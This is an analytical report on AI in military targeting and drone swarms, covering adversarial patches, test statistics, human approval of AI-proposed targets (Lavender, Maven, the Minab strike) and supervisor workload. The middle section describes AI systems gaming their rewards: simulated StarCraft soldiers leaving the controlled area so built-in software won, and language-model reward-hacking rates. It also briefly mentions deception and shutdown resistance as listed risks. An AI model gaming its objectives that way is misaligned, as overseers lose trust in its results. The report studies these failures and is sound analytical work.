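An enemy can deliberately try to fool a targeting system. One method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that researchers design by computer to make a detector miss or misidentify an object. A person can still easily recognize the object. Reifschneider added such patches to pictures of drone boats. The patches hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts when the patch's designer knew the detector or a closely related one, and in 5–8% when the detector was of a different kind. None of the 420 attempts made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

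All of those patches existed only on a computer, and printed ones have given mixed results. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested printed patches in overhead photographs of cars and found that they lowered an older detector's confidence, but the arrangement that worked best in simulation did not work best outdoors. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) detected no effect from printed decals on vehicles, but its test was too small to settle the matter. The test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the paper's simulation had predicted 12.1%. Patches seem to exploit a real weakness in detectors, but not reliably when the attacker doesn't know which detector the other side uses.

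Attackers can use ordinary disguise without knowing anything about the detector. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have attacked ships in the Red Sea with explosive boats. Some were converted fishing boats, and some carried dummies made to look like a crew. If a camera system labels such a boat "fishing boat", the label fits its shape but misses the danger. Reifschneider therefore adds radar, which measures how the boat moves. An attacker can still escape notice by moving like the boat it imitates, but it then has to approach more slowly, which may give the defenders more time. The disguise also puts real fishermen at risk, because guards at a port that has been attacked this way have reason to suspect every fishing boat.

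Sensors with AI can also be harder to fool than people. CSIS reports that recognition software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But the software needs constant updates with new battlefield pictures because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. Without them, good software may become mediocre within a few months.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

An engineer can often predict what ordinary software will do by reading its code, but cannot do this with a trained detector, because none of its millions of numbers individually represents "wheel" or "gun barrel". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, and that typically no theory guarantees how such a model will behave. Because the numbers are hard to interpret, failures are also hard to diagnose. Someone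 who recovers a drone can rerun its detector on the same picture and get the same wrong answer without learning why.

A trained targeting system can't be fully predicted because it can't be tested on every possible picture. Even a small colour picture, 640 dots wide and 640 high, consists of more than 1.2 million numbers, and there are far too many possible combinations for anyone to test them all. Testers have to use a sample and work out what it implies about the rest. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that AI weapons can't be fully predicted partly because they adapt in real time, but that is misleading for most detectors. The numbers in a detector normally stay fixed after training, so the same picture produces the same score.

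If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

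To show that a weapon attacks the wrong thing less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. One mistake would raise the number to about 47,000. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, an army that used 300,000 such drones a month in a war like the one in Ukraine could expect about 30 wrong attacks a month.

Published tests are usually much smaller. *AgilePE* (2026) reports ten flights in which two small drones, one trained to chase and the other to escape, flew against each other without a crash. The result is encouraging, but by the rule of three the crash rate could still be as high as 30% (an exact calculation gives 26%). The ten flights took less than 15 minutes altogether, so 30,000 of them would take about a month of continuous flying. Running that many trials with cheap drones is therefore inconvenient but possible, and simulators can run millions.

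The assumptions behind the rule are harder to meet. The trials have to be independent, so that each one adds new information. If Reifschneider's 420 attempts without a false "harmless" label were independent, they would imply that the rate of such errors is below 0.7%, but they used only a few dozen pictures for each detector, many of them more than once. With 35 independent trials and no such error, the rate could still be as high as 8 or 9%.

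The trials also have to resemble the situations in which the weapon will be used. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that finds landmines in pictures, shows why this matters even without an enemy. When the researchers tested the detectors in new surroundings instead of familiar ones, the ranking changed, and larger models did not consistently hold up better. A buyer who relied on the first test could therefore have chosen the wrong detector.

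In war, the enemy partly determines the conditions a weapon faces, so testers can't draw a representative sample of future battles. An army that learns how a weapon recognises trucks will change its trucks, and it can hold back a new tactic until the other side has finished testing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) concludes that better statistics can't solve this problem, because a test describes behaviour under the conditions of the test. Using the results to justify deployment requires a further argument about what will keep the system in check afterwards. Trials on a desert range can still reveal a bad weapon, and thirty thousand without a failure are useful evidence about how it performs there, but they can't establish its failure rate in a city under attack.

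### Strategies nobody planned

Besides learning to recognize targets, some systems learn what to do, by a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives points for good results and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more points. Nobody shows it the right move, so it can discover moves that its designers never considered.

In a well-known example from 2019, OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a small world with walls, boxes and ramps. The players earned points only for hiding or for finding the hiders. Over many millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach beforehand. The seekers then found a way to stand on top of a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, which the researchers had not known their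 simulator allowed.

A program can also collect the points without doing the job. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such surprises, describes a 2019 experiment that trained teams of simulated soldiers to fight in the computer game StarCraft II. Their scores rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the soldiers' behaviour. The soldiers were running out of the area where the learning program controlled them, and the game's built-in software then took over and won the fights.

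In more recent experiments, drones have discovered tactics that a military instructor would recognise. In *AgilePE*, an escaping drone practised in simulation against an opponent that was also learning. When it then faced a pursuer that followed fixed rules, it dashed behind the pursuer, slowed as the pursuer turned and circled outside its field of view. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones that had to catch another drone in a net learned to attack one after the other, so that a second was ready if the first missed. These tactics are good solutions to the task, unlike the trick in StarCraft, but the same process produced both, so the designers had to watch the results to find out which kind they had.

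Language models can exploit loopholes too. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models exploited them at rates from 0% to 13.9%, though newer models have since overtaken those it tested. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Finding no exploits in one simulator is therefore weak evidence that there will be none in another.

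Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the hide-and-seek experiment to argue that AI weapons can find opportunities their designers did not foresee. This warning is fair for weapons that learn tactics by trial and error, but it applies much less to the drones now in use in Ukraine, which seem to use learning mainly to recognise and follow objects. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, which suggests poor navigation rather than an unforeseen tactic. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) goes further and lists deception and resistance to shutdown among the dangers, but those concerns apply to agents much more capable than a program that scores pictures.

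### Reliable limits and unpredictable soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept nearly all of this and still reply that nobody needs to predict every detail. A commander may not care which of three trucks a drone attacks, as long as it attacks only trucks, only on this road and only in the next ten minutes. Engineers can write some of those limits as ordinary rules instead of having the system learn them. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes simulated F-16 fighters in which a learned program controls how the aircraft fights, while fixed rules that the program can't change handle collision avoidance, formation flying and the return to base.

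Fixed rules are also easier to check. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends using different methods for different parts of a machine, including formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers might prove, for example, that a drone never arms its warhead outside a given area, and test the detector separately. The proof would assume that the drone knows where it is, so an enemy could feed it a false position and cause it to arm outside the area, even with the rule unchanged. A learning program may also find a way to benefit from crossing a limit, as the one controlling the StarCraft soldiers did at the edge of the controlled area.

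The reply is strongest for limits of place and time, because a drone can measure its position and read a clock. A limit such as "only trucks" depends on the detector, and "only enemy trucks" also depends on whose trucks they are, which the detector may be unable to detect. In a town, limits of place and time reduce the number of people at risk, but which of those people are targeted still depends on the unpredictable part of the system.

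Human soldiers are unpredictable too, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfect predictability only of software. Soldiers panic, get tired and shoot at their own side, as Ramos's platoon did in Afghanistan. The analysts who did better than Maven were still wrong about one time in six. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of the operators missed an obvious event in the part of the scene they were watching, and the experienced ones did no better than the novices. Armies send soldiers into towns even though nobody can prove what a soldier will do.

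Soldiers and software fail in different patterns. Individual soldiers have different weaknesses, so when one misreads a scene, another nearby may not. Ten thousand drones with the same detector share every blind spot, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them until somebody updates the software. A soldier can also notice that a situation is strange and hold fire, whereas the Air Force's program was 90% confident while it was mostly wrong. But software doesn't get frightened, and engineers can replay its mistakes thousands of times. People and software should therefore be compared on the same task in the same conditions, including bad ones. On the Pentagon's figures for Maven, people did better than the software.

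## Human approval of machine-proposed targets

Armies often respond to doubts about targeting software by limiting it to proposing targets and leaving the final decision to a person. This protects people only if the reviewer can recognise and refuse a bad proposal.

### How software turns records into targets

A decision-support system starts with records that different people and machines collected for different purposes. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) lists satellite and aerial pictures, intercepted communications, informants, captured documents and public sources. The software has to match records that concern the same person or place. It might link a phone number in an intercepted call to a name in a captured document, and the name to an address. It then compares the combined file with a pattern, such as the habits of known fighters, and gives the file a score. Officers set a minimum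 score, and analysts judge whether each file that reaches it describes a lawful target. A commander then decides whether to attack.

The software can make mistakes when it links records. If a fighter gives his old phone to his brother, the software may still treat the phone as the fighter's and mark the brother's house as a target. If an informant and a captured list both took the number from the same out-of-date source, one mistake looks like three pieces of evidence. An analyst may find this harder to notice than a blurred picture of a truck, because nothing in the file looks wrong.

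Setting the minimum score involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold of a drone's classifier. This choice matters as much as any single approval, because an officer may make it once for thousands of people.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence behind a target's score. Some of that evidence has to be independent of the software, such as a photo taken that morning or a call to someone who knows the street, because a reviewer who only rereads the same file will repeat its mistakes. The reviewer also has to be competent, which includes knowing how the software tends to go wrong, and needs the authority to reject a target without being punished for missing a quota.

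A person reviewing targets needs expertise, time, current information and the freedom to reject a target, and more of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. An expert with an hour to spare can't tell from a five-year-old photograph that a barracks has since become a clinic. An analyst who has seen the new photograph still can't get the target rejected if the commander has already promised the general a certain number of strikes.

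An army could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing known false targets into the real proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test security staff this way, by showing fake images of weapons on X-ray screens. Even a simple count of refusals can reveal missed errors. If 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse only 1% of all proposals, they approve at least nine out of ten of the wrong ones.

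### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which is meant to recognise friendly aircraft. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

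In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their battery had poor access to the wider air picture, which might have corrected the mistake. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but waiting would have been hard for people who thought a missile was coming at them.

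Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Training people to overrule software more often would therefore replace some mistakes with others, unless they also had better information.

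### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews' trust in their equipment is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn tested for this bias with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds. After most answers, they received advice and could change their mind. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

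Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched in an estimated 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

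These rates include switches to correct advice, which are improvements, so they don't measure mistakes. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often this reliance does harm.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right.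 For the rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between the groups, and estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. The cadets got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who can recognise an aircraft need less advice. Their analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Another possible explanation is that the civilians took the test in 2022, when most people had much less experience of AI.

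Another result looks doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust of AI far more common than excessive trust. But the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so a 45% rate would mean that participants rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The figure is probably this high because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched answers. Many of those who "rejected" the advice had presumably given the same answer already.

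Military reviewers' working conditions probably make automation bias worse. The participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst often looks at a house only because software has proposed it. They could also see the aircraft, but an analyst can't tell from a photograph of a man whether he belongs to an armed group. The AI was also wrong half the time, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. A tired analyst who has just seen ninety good proposals is unlikely to examine the next one very closely. The cadets' 8% therefore can't serve as an estimate for a real targeting team, whose figure could be much higher.

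### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of hurried approval is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that during the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why it had marked someone. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with no connection to a militant group.

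Fortune (2024) reported officers' claims, which it could not verify, that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The data also included some civil defence workers. If they were among the examples used to train the system to recognise militants, it could have learned to give high scores to other rescue workers.

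If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would reveal that a woman was carrying a marked man's phone, but not that the system had marked a man wrongly. The 20-second check therefore failed mainly because it lacked relevant information, and spending a full minute confirming that the target was male would not have caught any more wrongly marked men.

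If the officers' account is right, the figures also suggest that the army could have spent longer on the reviews and mostly chose to keep them short. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, which 26 people could finish in one eight-hour day. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for 100 analysts. That is a lot of work in wartime, but possible for a large intelligence service.

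The IDF rejects the account. It published a long statement in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026.

| Question | Officers quoted by Abraham | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that marks suspected militants for possible attack | A database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence |
| Is a person's presence in it enough to make them a target? | In the first weeks, almost, after a brief check | No: an analyst must examine the evidence and an authorised intelligence officer must approve |
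| How long does the review take? | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure given |
| Who decides on the strike? | People, who often served only as a "rubber stamp" | An operational commander, after a separate assessment of each strike |

The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Much of the IDF's statement describes its rules, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF also insists that AI has never selected targets independently. This could be literally true even if the officers are right, because they too said that a person approved each target. The two sides disagree about whether that person really examined the target first. Records of how long reviewers spent on each file and how many they rejected would largely settle the question, but neither side has produced any.

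Later evidence has not settled it either. Kahn and colleagues think that reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They say this only in a footnote that relies on a December 2024 Washington Post article. If they are right, the commanders who set that level are more responsible for any mistakes than the analysts who checked the names.

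The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. Tech Times' *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on earlier investigations and 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence insiders. That is four times as many witnesses as in 2024, but some may be the same people, and the film is not fully independent confirmation because Abraham co-directed it.

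In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026), the military denies that its directives ever gave automatic permission to endanger a fixed number of civilians, such as the 20 for a junior operative that a person in the film mentions. It also objects that the interviewees had usually seen only the early intelligence stages, before other officers planned and approved the strikes. This is a reasonable objection to claims about the whole process, but the later stages mostly concern which weapon to use and how many civilians might die. If an analyst has wrongly identified a man as a militant, even officers who carefully weigh the military value of killing him are starting from a false premise.

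RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a London defence think tank, suggests that a review of under a minute would probably result from a mixture of automation bias, analysts' fatigue and pressure to produce many targets. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) offers some evidence of that pressure. It relays an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. After 35 days the army said that it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

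Ben Daniel argues that AI made killing on this scale possible by supplying thousands of targets that each looked defensible. The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so a reviewer could approve every file and never consider the total. This is a serious weakness of case-by-case approval, whatever software produces the cases. How much of the destruction depended on AI is less clear. According to the same account, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings, which suggests that the government might have bombed heavily without any target lists.

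Some critics call the system itself unlawful. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates international humanitarian law. A court would probably also want to know how officers used Lavender, and the testimony and denials still conflict on that point.

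### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used its own decision-support system, Maven, in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven recognises objects in images and now also combines data from many sources. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, a US Army unit using Maven needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. During the Iran war, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them.

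Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Several teams working at the same time could have spent longer than that on each target, so the rate alone does not prove that the targets were poorly examined. With *k* teams and *n* targets a day, each target can receive 86,400 × *k*/*n* seconds of a team's attention, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

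| Teams on duty at all times | Time per target, at 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Twenty teams would have had about 29 minutes for each target, which may be enough to compare a file with a recent photograph. Reviewers may also have had much longer, because the United States had planned the war and analysts could have prepared many of the targets weeks or months before it began. The number of reviewers and the time they spent are not public, so the pace of the strikes alone doesn't show whether the reviews were meaningful.

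The reduction in staff is a better reason for concern. If twenty people, all on duty around the clock, handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get 29 minutes of one person's work. With two thousand people, it would get 48 hours. Much of the work that Maven replaced was probably copying data from one system to another, and losing that work is not a problem in itself. But people who handle data by hand sometimes notice errors in it, and a faster system loses those accidental checks unless the army replaces them with deliberate ones.

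### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

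The explanation for the strike on the school depends mostly on unnamed officials. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on people involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, they blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline is misleading because they named AI as only one of several causes, and the Pentagon had announced no conclusion. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Newsweek also mentions unheeded warnings.

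If Maven did recommend the site, its software might have misread a picture, or it might have passed on an old database entry that a person had made years earlier. A misreading is plausible given the Pentagon's own figures for the software's accuracy, but the reports of outdated intelligence fit the old entry somewhat better. In that case an ordinary database could have led to the same strike, and the AI would have contributed only by making people less likely to check. A reviewer with only the old file could have spent 29 minutes on it and still approved the attack, while a recent photograph might have prevented the attack in much less time.

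The staff cuts fit this explanation too. Erfan reports that they had gutted an office responsible for protecting civilians. Such an office can provide people whose job is to look for reasons not to strike, which a targeting team tends to lack. With fewer of these people, a team has to rely more on what its software shows.

The companies involved have said little that helps settle the matter. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That could be true even if Maven recommended the school, because the software could have worked as intended with a wrong record. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which has since fought the Pentagon in court over limits on the model's use. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next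 Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Outsiders therefore can't treat Claude's involvement as established.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a person made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. He is probably right, but a human decision fits every explanation of the strike, including that the person barely looked at the target file. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. A Tomahawk flies to the location people give it, so a mistake in the target file can cause deaths even when the missile works perfectly.

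The Pentagon could answer many of these questions. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Nearly nine months after the strike, the public did not know who had approved the target, how long that person had spent on it or how old the pictures in the file were.

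## Fast weapons and large groups of drones

An army that plans its strikes in advance can usually give its reviewers more time, but a ship's crew under missile attack has to act before the missile hits. Large groups of drones can overwhelm a person even when each decision alone would leave plenty of time, because the decisions arrive faster than one person can deal with them.

### Twenty seconds to stop a missile

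Suppose a missile flies at 1,000 metres a second, about three times the speed of sound, and a ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. It will arrive in 20 seconds. Say the ship has to destroy the missile at least 4 kilometres away to be safe from debris. An interceptor that flies as fast as the missile needs 4 seconds to get there, so it has to leave within 12 seconds of detection. If the radar takes 3 seconds to confirm that the object is real, the crew has 9 seconds left to decide whether to fire.

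Those 9 seconds allow only one shot. The ship would need one second to see whether the first shot had missed, so to leave time for a second, it would have to fire the first about 2 seconds after detection, before the radar had confirmed anything. If four missiles arrive together, one person has just over 2 seconds for each.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in a 2026 policy paper that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about 7 seconds. These figures come partly from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers take in traffic, so they are only a rough guide for radar operators, who look at symbols. The group wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, except in defences that can't wait that long.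 This is hard to reconcile with its claim that human control was already meaningless in the Patriot accidents of 2003, when it says operators had ten seconds or less. According to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down a Tornado jet had about a minute. Five seconds might be enough for an operator to notice that something is badly wrong, but not to find out who is in a truck.

The case for automatic defence is strong when the alternative is being hit. A person with 2 seconds to approve each shot adds little, and a late approval can kill the whole crew. A captain still has hours beforehand to decide whether to switch the system on and which directions it should cover, and to judge whether airliners or friendly aircraft are likely to appear there. Countries have had such defences since at least the 1980s, according to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the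 Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that their automatic modes had seen little use in combat, so their long history is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

Crews also have to understand what the system will do when they switch it on. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a deliberate human step. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how an officer then ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The order set off an automatic attack, and the missile killed the pilot of the F/A-18. The officer either didn't know the system worked this way or forgot under pressure.

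Few attacks on the ground have a deadline as short as the missile's 20 seconds. A drone circling above a truck can usually wait half a minute for an answer if its radio link works, and the person only has to approve the target, not steer the drone. An army that removes the human decision from such attacks may gain speed or save staff, but it can't justify the change with the missile's deadline.

### More decisions than one person can review

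Suppose one person supervises *k* drones. Each drone raises a decision, such as whether an object is a lawful target, every *m* seconds on average, and the supervisor needs *s* seconds to review it. In *m* seconds the drones raise an average of *k* decisions, which take *ks* seconds to review, so the supervisor's load is *ks*/*m*. If the load is above 1, decisions arrive faster than the supervisor can review them, and the queue grows.

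If each of ten drones needs a decision every 300 seconds, and the supervisor takes 45 seconds to review each one, the supervisor's load is 10 × 45 / 300 = 1.5. In an hour, the drones need 120 decisions and the supervisor can review 80. The other 40 are still waiting, so a new one would wait half an hour for review. With five drones, the load is 0.75, which is manageable on average.

Even then, decisions arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random and each review takes the same time *s*, the average wait before a review begins is *Ls* / 2(1 − *L*), where *L* is the load.

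| Drones | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 34 seconds |
| 5 | 0.75 | 68 seconds |
| 6 | 0.90 | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
| 10 | 1.50 | Grows without limit |

Adding a sixth drone triples the wait for a decision. Real waits could be longer, because several drones that see the same convoy will all need decisions at once.

An army can reduce the load by adding supervisors, flying fewer drones or shortening the reviews. With 20-second reviews, ten drones produce a load of only 0.67, but an Israeli officer described checks of the same length in Gaza. The only other option is to require approval less often. A low load therefore doesn't prove that anyone is in control. If a person approves an area once and the software picks the targets inside it, the load falls almost to zero because the person no longer makes most of the decisions.

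*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that when robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number, and cites earlier work in which one person could handle eight to twelve. One person can handle many more by giving commands to whole groups. In November 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested this at a mock town on an army base in Kentucky, where one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed more than 100 ground and air vehicles, some of them simulated. The commander chose a "play" for a group, which Oregon State University compares to what a quarterback does in American football, and software assigned the vehicles.

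*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The study estimated two trained commanders' workload from measurements such as heart rate and speech, and only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload. Workload seems to have depended more on the number of separate decisions than on the number of machines. The longest overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, during a network failure, as a commander tried to give individual orders and the team restarted with just 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, that commander ran more than 100 with a mostly normal workload. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the job required a constant stream of specific orders.

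The exercise didn't test whether one person can judge 100 attacks, because nobody had to work out whether a person was armed. Printed markers stood in for fighters, bystanders and bombs, and the software looked up each marker's meaning in a table.

The number of drones a person supervises can also change suddenly, when some crash or reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 people with seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, asking for the colour of the one that disappeared. Adding or removing a few drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. When the group grew by eight or more, people did worse than when it had been that size all along. The test was small and much simpler than supervising weapons, but it suggests that a supervisor who copes with 20 drones may not cope as well just after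 the group grows from 8 to 20.

### How a swarm divides its work

Journalists often call any large drone attack a swarm. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit oil sites in Saudi Arabia, but Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* notes that the drones did not communicate to pick their targets. Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the Ukrainian-American software company Swarmer, uses a stricter definition, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Under his definition, every drone has the same information as the others and can make its own decisions, and the group has no leader whose loss would stop it.

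Engineers can coordinate a large group of drones in several ways, and a common one resembles an auction. Each drone broadcasts its position, its remaining battery and what it has detected, so that all of them hold roughly the same list of tasks. For each task, every drone calculates how well placed it is to do it and broadcasts the result as a bid. Since they all apply the same rule to the same bids, they agree on the winner without a central computer. If the winner stops transmitting, the others auction its task again.

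This makes the group hard to stop by jamming one link or shooting down one drone, but it also requires a lot of communication. If every drone sends its updates separately to every other drone, three drones send 6 messages per round, 25 send 600 and 100 send 9,900. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025).

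Sharing the work also makes an attack harder to explain afterwards. In a hypothetical case, one drone films a tractor and gives it a score of 0.6 for "military vehicle", too low for an attack. A second drone films it from a similar angle, and the software combines the two reports into a score above the threshold. The second report adds little real evidence, because both drones have the same classifier and the same weaknesses. A third drone is closest, wins the auction and destroys the tractor without having examined it, so no single drone both identified the target and attacked it. If one message had arrived a second later, another drone might have attacked, or none. Investigators would need the records of all three drones to reconstruct this, but the attack destroyed at least one of the drones. They could still examine the decisions people made before the attack about the area, the threshold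 and the rule for combining reports.

### What swarms had done by late 2026

Drones can coordinate their flight, divide up an attack on a target that a person chose, or choose targets together. There is good evidence for the first two.

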